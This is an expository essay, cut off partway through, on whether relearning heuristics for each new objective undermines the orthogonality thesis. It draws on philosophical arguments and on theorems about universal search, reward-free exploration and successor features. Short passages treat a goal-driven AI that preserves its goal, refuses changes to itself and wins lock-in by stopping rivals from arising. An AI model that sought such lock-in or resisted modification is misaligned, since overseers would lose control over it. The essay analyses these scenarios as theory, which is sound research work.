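# Relearning heuristics for each new objective: what it costs and what it means for the orthogonality thesis

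## The orthogonality thesis and the appeal to a general learning algorithm

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. A very capable machine could aim to cure diseases or to fill the planet with paperclips. The thesis matters in the study of risks from artificial intelligence because it implies that we can't infer that a system will have decent goals just because it is highly intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

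Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Under that definition, the thesis is close to saying that a procedure that searches for effective plans can search for plans to do anything. He allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds a caveat with wider consequences in a footnote, where he writes that combinations of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without it being easy for anyone to build a superintelligent agent with a goal of their choosing.

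Efficient planning in any large problem depends on heuristics, which are learned or hand-written guides to which options are worth considering in a search. A heuristic that suits one goal may be useless for another, and some critics of the orthogonality thesis base their arguments on this. One reply is that the generality lies in a learning algorithm that builds new heuristics for each new goal. The strength of that reply depends on how many resources the relearning takes and whether some goals require more than others.

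### The weak and the strong thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, such as making paperclips, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that the only difficulty it involves is working out how to achieve the goal. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines rich aliens who offer to pay a fortune for every paperclip. Under the strong form, however well people could work out how to make paperclips for the money, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well.

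The word "tractable" excludes goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nobody could do this, so an agent's failure at it is no evidence against the thesis. But the exclusion covers only the difficulty of finding outward actions that achieve the goal. If agents had special trouble keeping goals other than kindness, or building successors that share those goals, Yudkowsky would count this against the thesis.

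Both forms are claims that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs. Yudkowsky's example of a limited design is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its sensory input, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to want large diamonds in the outside world. This does not refute the thesis, because some other design might be able to have that goal, and the same defence applies to any criticism of a single architecture.

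(The labels are not standard. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use "strong" for the claim that intelligence and goals combine freely in every environment and "weak" for the claim that they do so in some environment. Yudkowsky's sense is the one that bears on relearning, because it concerns how hard the agent is to build and run.)

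### The planner with a replaceable objective

The most direct argument for the thesis is constructive. An agent can be built from three parts: a world model that predicts what each action leads to, an objective that scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best score. Replacing only the objective gives an agent with a different goal. Stuart Armstrong remarks in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is trivially true for agents of this design.

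Armstrong also offers a version of the argument for agents that don't divide so cleanly into parts. Suppose someone could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world, and answers them accurately. If the Oracle were connected to a human-level AI with some goal G, the AI could ask it what each available decision would lead to and choose the one that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that such Oracles are impossible, which is odd because a superintelligence with any goal must be able to predict consequences.

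The argument is conclusive only for agents with unlimited resources. AIXI, the theoretical ideal on which AIXI-tl is modelled, maximises whatever reward signal its designer plugs in, but no computer could run it. Armstrong concedes that agents of this kind are impossible in practice or need enormous amounts of computation. Yudkowsky challenges sceptics on this point, arguing that they must claim the step from unlimited to realistic computation can succeed for some goals and must fail for others. The challenge is fair, but the construction does not cover that step, because any agent that could be run in practice needs heuristics everywhere, whereas one with unlimited computation can do without them.

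The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone can construct a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that one system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Only the fully modular planner has the runtime kind, and planning afresh at every step takes so much computation that engineers avoid it. Instead they use amortisation, which stores the results of past search so that later decisions take little computation. The stored results depend on the objective used in that search.

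### Why a search needs guidance, and why the guidance goes stale

If an agent has *b* options at each step and a plan takes *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ possible plans. With 10 options and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Chess, with roughly 35 legal moves in a position and 80 moves in a game, has more than 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves.

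Two kinds of heuristic reduce these numbers. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in a situation, so the search can skip unpromising actions. If it leaves 3 of 10 options at each step, the number of 20-step plans falls to about 3.5 billion, which take about three and a half seconds to check. A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation, so the search can stop early and use the estimate in place of the remaining steps. Stopping after 6 steps leaves a million plans, and using both heuristics leaves 729. These reductions are useful only if the heuristics are good.

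Google Research's *AlphaGo*, a blog post on the program that mastered Go, describes two networks that guide the program's search. A policy network narrows the search to the moves most likely to lead to a win, and a value network estimates the winner in each position so that the search need not run to the end of the game. Both networks are defined in terms of winning. If the aim were instead to capture as many stones as possible regardless of the result, the rules and the search procedure could stay the same, but the networks would still select moves and evaluate positions for winning rather than for capturing stones.

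Pathfinding shows exactly where the objective enters. Agostinelli (2026), in *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*, treats a problem as a domain (the states, the actions and the cost of each action) together with a start state and a goal. A standard method called A\* search explores next whichever state has the lowest sum of two numbers: the cost of getting there, and a heuristic *h*(*s*, *g*), which estimates the remaining cost from state *s* to goal *g*. A neural network learns *h* by repeated correction towards a target. If *s* already satisfies the goal, the target is 0. Otherwise it is

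*h*′(*s*, *g*) = the minimum, over all actions *a*, of *c*(*s*, *a*) + *h*(*T*(*s*, *a*), *g*),

where *c* is the cost of the action and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state it leads to. The goal determines only which states get a zero. But each round of correction carries the effect of those zeros one step further back, until the estimate for every state depends on them.

A value function learned for an old objective can make search slower than having no heuristic at all, as a small example shows. On an unbounded grid, where each move to a neighbouring square has length 1, suppose a value function holds the exact distance from every square to a target 20 squares east of the start. The target then moves to 20 squares west of the start. With the correct distances for the new target, A\* explores 20 squares before reaching it. With no heuristic, it explores at least 761. With the old value function,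 it explores at least 1,541, because each step west adds 1 to the distance travelled and 1 to the estimated distance remaining, so the search covers the area around the old target first. The search still reaches the new target here, but it would not in a problem the size of chess.

Some heuristics remain useful when the objective changes. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) points out that people routinely take on odd new jobs without learning a new set of heuristics for each. He argues that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the exact objective. In the grid, the stored distances to one target stopped being useful when the target moved, but a rule for estimating the distance to any target would still have worked. He also describes problem relaxation, a general way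 to produce heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the original. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic.

Relaxation needs no training, so its performance matters for the dispute. In *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems*, Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli (2024) ran a general planner with the Fast Forward heuristic, which is derived by relaxation, on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Within 200 seconds per problem it solved 80.8%, while searches with learned heuristics solved all of them. For one family of puzzles, then, a heuristic that needs no training for a new goal can solve most problems, though learning still improves the results.

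### The reply, in premises

Armstrong gives an early form of the appeal to learning. He imagines a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and asks it to design and train an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If it could succeed, then an efficient agent with goal G is possible, whether or not the super-agent is. To deny the thesis, one must therefore hold that no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) would produce a highly efficient agent for G. Spelled out for realistic systems, the reply goes roughly like this:

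1. In large problems, an agent with realistic computing power needs heuristics to find good plans.
2. Heuristics that serve one objective can mislead a search for another, so no searcher with a fixed set of heuristics is efficient for every objective.
3. One learning algorithm, a procedure that turns experience and an objective into a trained system, can produce a good searcher for more or less any tractable objective.
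4. The cost of running it on a new objective reflects only how hard that objective is to achieve.
5. So for any tractable objective an efficient agent is possible, and building it involves no further difficulty.

The first two premises incorporate the critics' point about fixed planners. The third is enough for the weak thesis, which requires only that a good trained system exist for each goal, even if training it took a million years. Armstrong's thought experiment supports only the weak thesis, because resources are no constraint on his super-agent. The strong thesis also needs the fourth premise, an empirical claim about the resources required, which doesn't follow from the first three.

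### A new objective or a new environment

A system's objective is what it is scored on or tries to bring about, and its environment is the set of rules or dynamics that determine what each action leads to. The orthogonality thesis is about goals, so the cleanest test would change the objective and keep the environment the same. Many famous examples change both. The program AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess and Go separately, but the two games differ in their boards, pieces and legal moves as well as their winning conditions. Its success therefore cannot show how much of the relearning was due to the new objective.

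War games offer a clearer example of a changed objective. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes a player who sets out to take a strategic location and then receives orders to fall back and reinforce elsewhere. The terrain and units behave as before, and only the objective has changed. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, normally works towards one specific objective. The report predicted that transfer to a different objective would remain hard for some time unless training had already included such changes, and that planners with a model of the game would adjust better. None of the benchmarks it considered varied the objective, which may partly explain why clean evidence is scarce.

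Khandelwal and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the environment changes but the goal stays the same. They kept the target arrangement of the sliding puzzle and altered which moves were legal, for example by allowing tiles to move diagonally. DeepCubeA, an earlier system that learns heuristics for puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, needs training from scratch after even a slight change of this kind. It is also limited in the goals it can take. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal note in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* that methods like it assume either a predetermined goal or goals given as fully specified states.

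Changes to the domain and changes to the objective can be hard to tell apart. Agostinelli counts the cost of each action as part of the domain, but costs also affect the score. For example, if a courier must now save fuel instead of time, the roads stay the same but the objective changes.

### What retraining costs

Retraining a system to reach a given skill on a new objective takes extra experience, computation and human work. Khandelwal and colleagues report figures for the first two. DeepCubeA needs 10 billion training examples for each version of the puzzle, and training heuristics of this type can take days on several high-end graphics processors.

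Human work is easier to overlook. DeepXube, Agostinelli's software, applies one training procedure to many domains, but for each domain someone still has to write code that generates practice problems, picks a valid action, computes the next state and the transition cost, and tests whether the goal has been reached. Someone also has to choose a neural network and a way of feeding states and goals into it. For Rubik's Cube, a good way to generate practice problems is to scramble a solved cube. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, moves are not reversible, so the programmer has to write a backward version in which the player pulls the boxes. When only the objective changes, most of this code can stay, and the main thing to rewrite is the goal test. Changing the objective should therefore take much less human work than adding a domain, but if the network is retrained from scratch, it may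 need as much experience and computation as before.

Using fewer training examples does not always save a proportionate amount of time. For each puzzle size, Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a single network that takes the list of legal moves as an input, so it can handle rule changes that were not in its training. The network was trained on about 1 billion examples, a tenth as many as DeepCubeA, but each example took longer to produce because it came from a newly generated variant of the puzzle.

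That network also replaces work specific to each objective with fixed work, which developers do once for many objectives. Designing the algorithm is fixed work, and so is a long initial training run that serves many objectives. If *F* is the fixed work and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the amounts of work specific to each objective, then *n* objectives take *F* + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ in total. DeepCubeA has to be trained again for every variant. The single network needs no further training for a new variant, but it loses a little solution quality. On the 24-puzzle with ordinary moves, its solutions were about 3.7% longer. Agostinelli and colleagues make a similar trade-off for goals by training a heuristic to cover many of them.

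A low *c* for each objective can therefore mean that relearning takes little training, or only that most of the training was done beforehand. For the strong thesis, the size of *F* matters less than how much *c* varies between objectives. A huge amount of initial training that helped every goal equally would favour none of them. But if two goals were equally easy to achieve and needed very different amounts of training, that would be a direct problem for the fourth premise.

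## Philosophical arguments about what a retraining cost would show

Critics and defenders of the orthogonality thesis mostly agree that a new objective requires new training, but they disagree about what the cost of retraining would show. Some critics treat it as evidence that intelligence and goals are not independent. Defenders tend to answer that the thesis concerns which agents could exist, not how easy they would be to build. The critics' arguments involve several different costs, though both sides often treat them as one, and some of these costs do not count against the thesis.

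### The price of keeping goals and competence apart

Amortisation fits a system's policy or value function to a single reward. According to the blog post that distinguished orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime, it can also fit the system's representation of the world to that reward. For example, if engineers reward a sorting robot for separating parts by shape, nothing in that training pushes its network to register colour. If they later want the parts sorted by colour, the robot has to learn both to see colour and to sort by it.

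A system ready for any goal would have to keep all the information that some goal might need. The post's author links this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which say that no method beats the rest when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, designs range from specialists that need few resources to generalists that need many. How steeply resource needs rise with generality would then determine whether a few general systems or many narrow ones do most of the work.

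This argument is convincing about efficient design, but it doesn't show that any goal is harder to have than another. A robot that first learned to sort by colour would have ignored shape in the same way. When a reader objected that the thesis had always been about design, the author conceded that the property under discussion needed another name and suggested "well factoredness".

A measurement of retraining could also easily mislead, because the amount of training the robot needs to learn colour depends on what it learned before. A fair comparison between two goals therefore has to start both from the same system, or from an untrained one.

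### Whether limited agents have separate goals at all

In 2024 Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, which says that values tend to change as intelligence increases but do not all converge on the same ones. Taylor doubts that agents can be divided into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which do not change with thought. Several of Taylor's arguments are relevant to how much relearning a new objective would require.

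One argument concerns consistency. A single utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, can represent an ideally rational agent's preferences, but no realistic agent can compute which actions maximize it in a complex environment. Less intelligent agents therefore have less consistent preferences. More intelligent agents should come closer to the ideal, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences through a series of bad trades. Intelligence and values are then correlated, as Taylor says, but the correlation is with the consistency of the values and leaves their content open, since preferences about paperclips can be as consistent as preferences about kindness.

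Competence can also be defined without assuming ideal rationality. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a limited agent by a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth *n*, which caps how complex the goals can be. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the limited agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. This definition is useful for studying retraining because it lets us compare an agent's skill at different goals without penalising it for goals at which even the best agent often fails.

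Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can describe the same behaviour. For example, an agent might think rain and dry weather equally likely. If we raise its probability for rain to 2/3, lower its probability for dry weather to 1/3, and halve the value it places on every outcome in the rain, the expected value of each action falls to two thirds of what it was, so the agent ranks its actions as before. Since both descriptions fit its behaviour and beliefs plainly change with intelligence, Taylor infers that values probably change too. Taylor counts this among the weaker arguments, and it has little bearing on how hard retraining is, because the training takes the same time under either description.

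The arguments about concepts threaten the strong thesis more. Goals refer to things in the agent's picture of the world, and a better picture may not contain those things. "Paperclip" is a natural category for an agent of roughly human intelligence, but an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics would have to translate it. Taylor adds that if the strong thesis holds, the shortest program for an agent should be about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a statement of its goal. A goal that reuses concepts already present in the agent's machinery would need a shorter statement, so some combinations of intelligence and goal would be simpler than others.

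A defender of the orthogonality thesis can answer that a different goal might come with different machinery, in which that goal's concepts are easy to use. This reply fails if every efficient mind needs certain concepts, because goals stated in those concepts would have an advantage in all such minds. Nobody has measured such an advantage. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from moving together perfectly, but admits to being unsure what that number measures.

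### Values as filters

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out before the poison can kill it. He calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection. He thinks perception works similarly, since vision favours dangers and opportunities over the neutral background. Values therefore act as filters that determine what deserves attention, and he thinks an intelligence without them would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. For example, a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

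Heuristics reduce the number of possibilities to consider, but Heylighen says most of them suit only one type of problem. The general method he allows is hill-climbing, which repeatedly takes whichever next step looks better and so needs a measure of "better" at each step. He argues that large language models can handle the many possibilities because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, absorbing human values in the process. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. Forcing such a model to consider only paperclip output would bring back the explosion of possibilities.

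Much of this restates the need for guidance in a search, which defenders accept. Heylighen also claims that the guidance must come from values other than the final goal, but he doesn't establish this. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned to filter moves very effectively by training only to win games against itself. A filter for paperclips could direct attention to wire, energy and factories. Heylighen is right that nobody could list every obstacle to paperclip production, from termites to sunspots, but the same is true of curing malaria.

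His point about where a filter for the open world would come from is stronger. Humans evolved theirs over a very long time, and language models now learn much of it from human writing. There is no such stock of examples for a goal far from human concerns, so learning a filter for that goal might take more training. How much more is unclear, since most of what people have written about metals, machines and markets would be as useful to a paperclip maker as to anyone else.

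### Possible agents and buildable ones

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* asks whether anyone could realistically create a general intelligence with a given goal. Its author thinks the evidence so far suggests not. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines represent nothing beyond the 64 squares. Language prediction has led to wider abilities, but the author still found language models poor with images and inconsistent even with text. Each failure to get general intelligence out of a narrow objective is evidence, though usually weak, that narrow training signals can't produce it.

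The engineering question is a good one, but these examples do little to answer it. A chess engine's environment is as narrow as its objective, so either could explain its limits. Predicting the next word is also a narrow objective, but it has produced some of the broadest systems yet built, which now handle images and carry out long tasks as agents. This suggests that breadth depends more on the variety of the training data than on the richness of the objective. A simple final goal can also require broad skill. Yudkowsky notes that people offered a fortune for paperclips would still grow food and do whatever science helped them make more paperclips.

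Defenders also reply more generally that the thesis is about which designs are possible, not which ones researchers will build. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies it must claim that, for some goal, a highly motivated human society with a million years, huge resources and deep knowledge of AI would fail to design an efficient agent that pursues it. No amount of retraining that a laboratory could report would show this.

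Armstrong's version of the thesis leaves out goals that would stop the agent from functioning, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or five years to check each time. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks a related point refutes the thesis, because some goals don't fit into a world model that is too simple. But Bostrom had already allowed for limits of memory, and a richer world model would remove the problem, so the objection rules out complicated goals only for simple minds.

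The reply about possible designs defends only a claim about which designs are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates that claim from a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and objects that people defend the first while drawing conclusions from the second. Anyone who uses the thesis to forecast AI systems' goals relies on something closer to the bolder claim. The amount of retraining a new objective requires matters a great deal for such forecasts, even where it does not count against the thesis itself.

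### Three patterns of cost

The strong thesis already allows for the difficulty of working out how to achieve a goal, and learning the right heuristics is part of that work. A hired agent, which wants something else and makes paperclips for the pay, also has to learn which wire to buy and which machines to run. So a paperclip maker's need for paperclip heuristics doesn't count against the thesis. It would be a problem for the thesis if an agent that wants paperclips needed retraining that the hired agent didn't, or if some goals required more retraining than their difficulty explains.

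The cost *c* of learning a goal to a fixed level of skill can therefore be split into parts:

*c* = *a* + *d* + *e*

Here *a* is the same for every goal, *d* reflects how hard the goal is to achieve, and *e* is whatever remains. Suppose a workshop robot could have the goal of making paperclips, buttons or watches. Paperclips and buttons are equally easy, with *d* = 10 days of training, and watches are harder, with *d* = 40. The table gives the retraining time in days for three cases. In the first, relearning takes 30 days whatever the goal. In the second, the goal's difficulty adds to that. In the third, buttons also take another 30 days for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

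| Goal | Equal cost | Cost that tracks difficulty | Goal-specific cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Buttons | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Watches | 30 | 70 | 70 |

If the retraining cost is the same for every goal, both forms of orthogonality survive, however large that cost is. The strong form also survives if the cost tracks difficulty, because the thesis does not imply that watches are as easy to make as paperclips. Only the last column counts against the strong form. Buttons and watches both take 70 days of retraining there, but only the figure for buttons is evidence against the strong form, so the size of a retraining cost alone cannot show whether that form is false. The weak form survives in all three columns, and would fail only if some tractable goal had an extra retraining cost that no possible design could meet.

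The test is useless if people measure difficulty by the training cost itself, because *e* would then be zero by definition. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid this, since he presents the thesis as true in practice, not by a convenient definition of the problem. In principle, the hired agent's training time provides an independent measure of difficulty. If the hired agent learns to make buttons in 40 days and an agent that wants buttons needs 70, wanting buttons adds 30 days.

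Current systems rarely have final goals clear enough for that comparison, so researchers need substitutes. The cleanest substitute is a pair of symmetric goals. On an empty grid, a target 20 squares to the east is exactly as hard to reach as one 20 squares to the west, so if an untrained system consistently needed more training for one of them, difficulty could not be the reason. Most pairs of goals lack this symmetry, and the estimate of *e* for them can be no better than the estimate of *d*.

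Even if an algorithm clearly needed extra retraining for some goals, that would at first count only against that algorithm. The orthogonality thesis is about the best design for each goal, and another algorithm might remove the difference or reverse it. The result would be much harder to dismiss if many unrelated algorithms needed extra retraining for the same goals. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that powerful systems can reliably retrain themselves only on goals defined directly over their sense data, which could produce this pattern.

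Some odd goals would fail the test, but we would learn little from their failure. One commenter on orthogonality proposed the goal of covering the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal is short to state, but an agent that has it may be very hard to build. Yudkowsky excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think rather than what it should bring about. This seems fair as long as defenders of the thesis don't extend the exclusion to every goal that requires a lot of retraining.

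### What competition adds

The April 2026 post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* moves the argument from single agents to populations. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but denies that we should expect one to prevail. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals centre on gaining intelligence and keeping options open have a systematic advantage. An agent with a thin goal such as paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, while its rivals need to do neither.

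The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and resources for as long as they are useful and make its paperclips later. The author accepts that it could behave this way but thinks the upkeep of the goal would still slow it down. Whether that matters depends on what kind of cost the upkeep is. Suppose every agent's resources double each year:

- If an agent starts 30 days late because its goal took longer to learn, it stays about 5.5% smaller than its rivals for good.
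- If it starts with 100 units and pays a flat 5 units at the beginning of each year, it ends up about 10% smaller.
- If it pays 5% of everything it has each year, then after 50 years an otherwise identical rival is 13 times as large.

Selection could act strongly only on the last of these, and the post contains no argument that the resources needed to remember what a paperclip is would grow in proportion to the agent. It seems more natural for them to stay constant. An agent with the rival goal, intelligence, also has to keep deciding what its goal means, since, as one commenter observed, there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent. Bostrom noted in 2012 that an agent may have reason to discard parts of its goal that take more resources to store than they are likely to be worth. That pressure is strongest on complicated values like those of humans, and would favour the thin goal.

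Competition also doesn't track the distinction that the three-way test relies on. In the last column of the table, watchmakers and button makers both need 70 days, so selection would penalise them equally. Hard goals could therefore die out in a competitive world even if the strong thesis were true, and their disappearance would not show that they carried a surcharge. Several commenters raised similar objections. One argued that both forms of the thesis concern what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. The author replied that the strong form says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that this was the claim in dispute. The commenter is right on Yudkowsky's wording, though the selection argument is still relevant to forecasts.

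Other commenters doubted that selection favours intelligence at all. Thinking uses energy, so competition also selects against unnecessary thought, and one commenter imagined simple, fast-spreading replicators consuming the available resources. Another pointed to ants, which do extremely well without being clever. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. A third participant added that intelligence makes up for the energy it uses by opening up new resources, which has been true of humans so far.

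Commenters also disagreed about whether goals drift as understanding grows. One remarked that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that gaining or losing belief in God can change a person's aims a great deal. These are anecdotes about people, but they suggest that the work needed to maintain a goal depends on which beliefs change, and that many goals may need almost none.

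The author treats lock-in as the crux of the dispute. A system with a thin goal would need to win only once if it could then stop rivals from arising. The author doubts that this would end the pressure to become more intelligent, because holding on to power would remain hard and require constant vigilance. But a ruler with no rivals can survive being inefficient, so the extra retraining that would have been fatal in a close race would only slow it down.

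## Theorems on reusing what was learned for one objective

Mathematicians have proved that one algorithm can handle every precisely defined problem, which supports part of the argument from a general learning algorithm. They have proved much less about whether the resources it needs depend only on how hard each objective is, and the useful results hold only for restricted environments or objectives.

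### Universal search and its constants

Some problems have answers that are easy to check, such as finding a route through a maze. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, solves all such problems with one procedure. It runs every possible program in parallel and checks the answers they produce. Because there are infinitely many programs, it gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. If a program of *l* bits needs time *t* to find a correct answer and check it, the whole search takes at most 2ˡ × *t*, as Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

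Suppose a 20-bit program solves a maze in one millisecond. Levin search needs at most 2²⁰ milliseconds, or about 17 and a half minutes. If the shortest fast program has 60 bits, about the length of an eight-letter word, the limit rises to roughly 37 million years. The factor 2ˡ is a constant because it stays the same for larger mazes, but it makes the method impractical, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which use a carefully chosen programming language and reuse subroutines from earlier, simpler problems.

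The choice of programming language matters for orthogonality because it can make a universal method favour some objectives over others. In the more general form that *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes, each program's share of the time depends on the prior probability the designer assigns it. If the best paperclip program has probability 2⁻²⁰ and an equally fast button program has 2⁻³⁰, the time limit is 1,024 times higher for buttons, though another language could reverse this.

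Hutter's own algorithm avoids the multiplying factor. It takes a formal specification of a problem and divides its computing time among three jobs. One tenth goes to listing mathematical proofs and picking out those that show that some program meets the specification within a stated time. Another tenth goes to calculating these time limits for the input at hand. The remaining eight tenths go to running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. The total time *T* satisfies

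*T* ≤ 5*t* + *ku* + *c*,

where *t* is the proven time limit of any correct program, *u* is the time needed to calculate that limit, and *k* and *c* do not depend on the input. The bound covers even the best provable program that nobody has discovered yet. For large enough inputs, and limits that are quick to calculate, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than that program.

The problem is the size of *c*, which is roughly 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × *L*² for a proof of *L* bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, *c* is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10²⁸³ years, and most real proofs that a program is correct are far longer. No problem that people will ever want to solve is nearly large enough to make a constant of this size negligible. Hutter warns about this, noting that the usual notation for growth rates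 treats 10⁴² as equivalent to 1.

The constant also varies between objectives. If the shortest proof for one objective is 10 bits longer than for another, *c* is about 1,000 times larger. The theorem therefore supports the weak thesis for well-defined problems, because one procedure can handle them all, but it doesn't settle the strong thesis. A better algorithm might avoid most of the computation, since Hutter's result is only an upper bound on what the best algorithm needs, as *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) points out. Hutter also says that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. These include most of the goals in the orthogonality debate, because formally specifying paperclip production would require a formal description of the physical world.

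### Exploring once for every reward

Theorists get more informative bounds by assuming a small environment that stays the same while the objective changes. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) considers an environment with *S* states and *m* actions, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, the action and the step. An episode lasts *H* steps, and a reward function gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It then loses access to the environment, receives any number of reward functions, and must find, for each one, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

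Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes required is:

- *S* *m* *H*² / ε² for one reward function that the agent knows in advance;
- at least *S*² *m* *H*² / ε² for every possible reward function;
- at most *S*² *m* *H*⁵ / ε² for every possible reward function with the algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose.

Being ready for every reward therefore takes at least about *S* times as much exploration as learning for one, or about 1,000 times as much in an environment with 1,000 states. An agent that knows its reward only has to estimate one number for each action, which is how good the next state will be on average. An agent that doesn't know its reward has to learn how likely each possible next state is, because a later reward could depend on any of them. Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound with environments in which an action leads to many states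 with almost equal probability, and the reward determines which of the small differences in probability matter.

The algorithm creates a reward for reaching each state at each step and learns policies that get there. It then follows a random mixture of these policies and records what happens. The data are good enough for all reward functions at once, even those an opponent has chosen to be difficult. Every goal therefore requires close to the same amount of experience.

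But the same guarantee in units of reward can allow very different levels of skill on different goals. The algorithm may neglect states that even the best policy almost never reaches. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 only if the agent succeeds, and the best possible policy succeeds one time in a million. A policy that never tries always fails, but its expected reward is within 0.000001 of the best, so it meets the guarantee for any larger ε. It would not count as competent under a definition relative to the best agent, like the one in *General agents contain world models*.

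Each new reward also needs new planning. The agent can work backwards through its table of estimated probabilities, which takes about *S*² × *m* × *H* multiplications. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is 200 million, which a modern computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Chess has too many positions for such a table, so planning there needs heuristics. The theorem shows that an agent can gather experience once and use it for every objective, but planning for each objective can still take a lot of computation.

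The factor of *S* may also be too pessimistic for a short list of objectives. Jin and colleagues left open whether preparing for a few rewards, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would need only *S* rather than *S*². Other work, such as *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), replaces the table of states with *d* numerical features. For a setting of this kind, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a bound of order *d*³*H*⁶ log(1/δ) / ε², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it holds only if a linear function of the features describes the environment.

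### Successor features

An agent can avoid most of the planning too if it stores what its policies lead to instead of how much reward they earn. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features:

*r* = φ · *w*.

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes what happened in the step, *w* is a list of weights that expresses the objective, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following policy π is the expected sum of later rewards, with a reward *i* steps later multiplied by γⁱ for some discount γ below 1. Since *w* is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

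*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[φ₁ · *w* + γφ₂ · *w* + γ²φ₃ · *w* + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · *w* = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

The successor features ψ depend on the environment and the policy but not on the objective. They satisfy the same kind of recursive equation as an ordinary value function, with features in place of rewards, so existing algorithms can learn them. When the objective changes, the agent computes the value of each stored policy by taking the dot product of its ψ with the new *w*.

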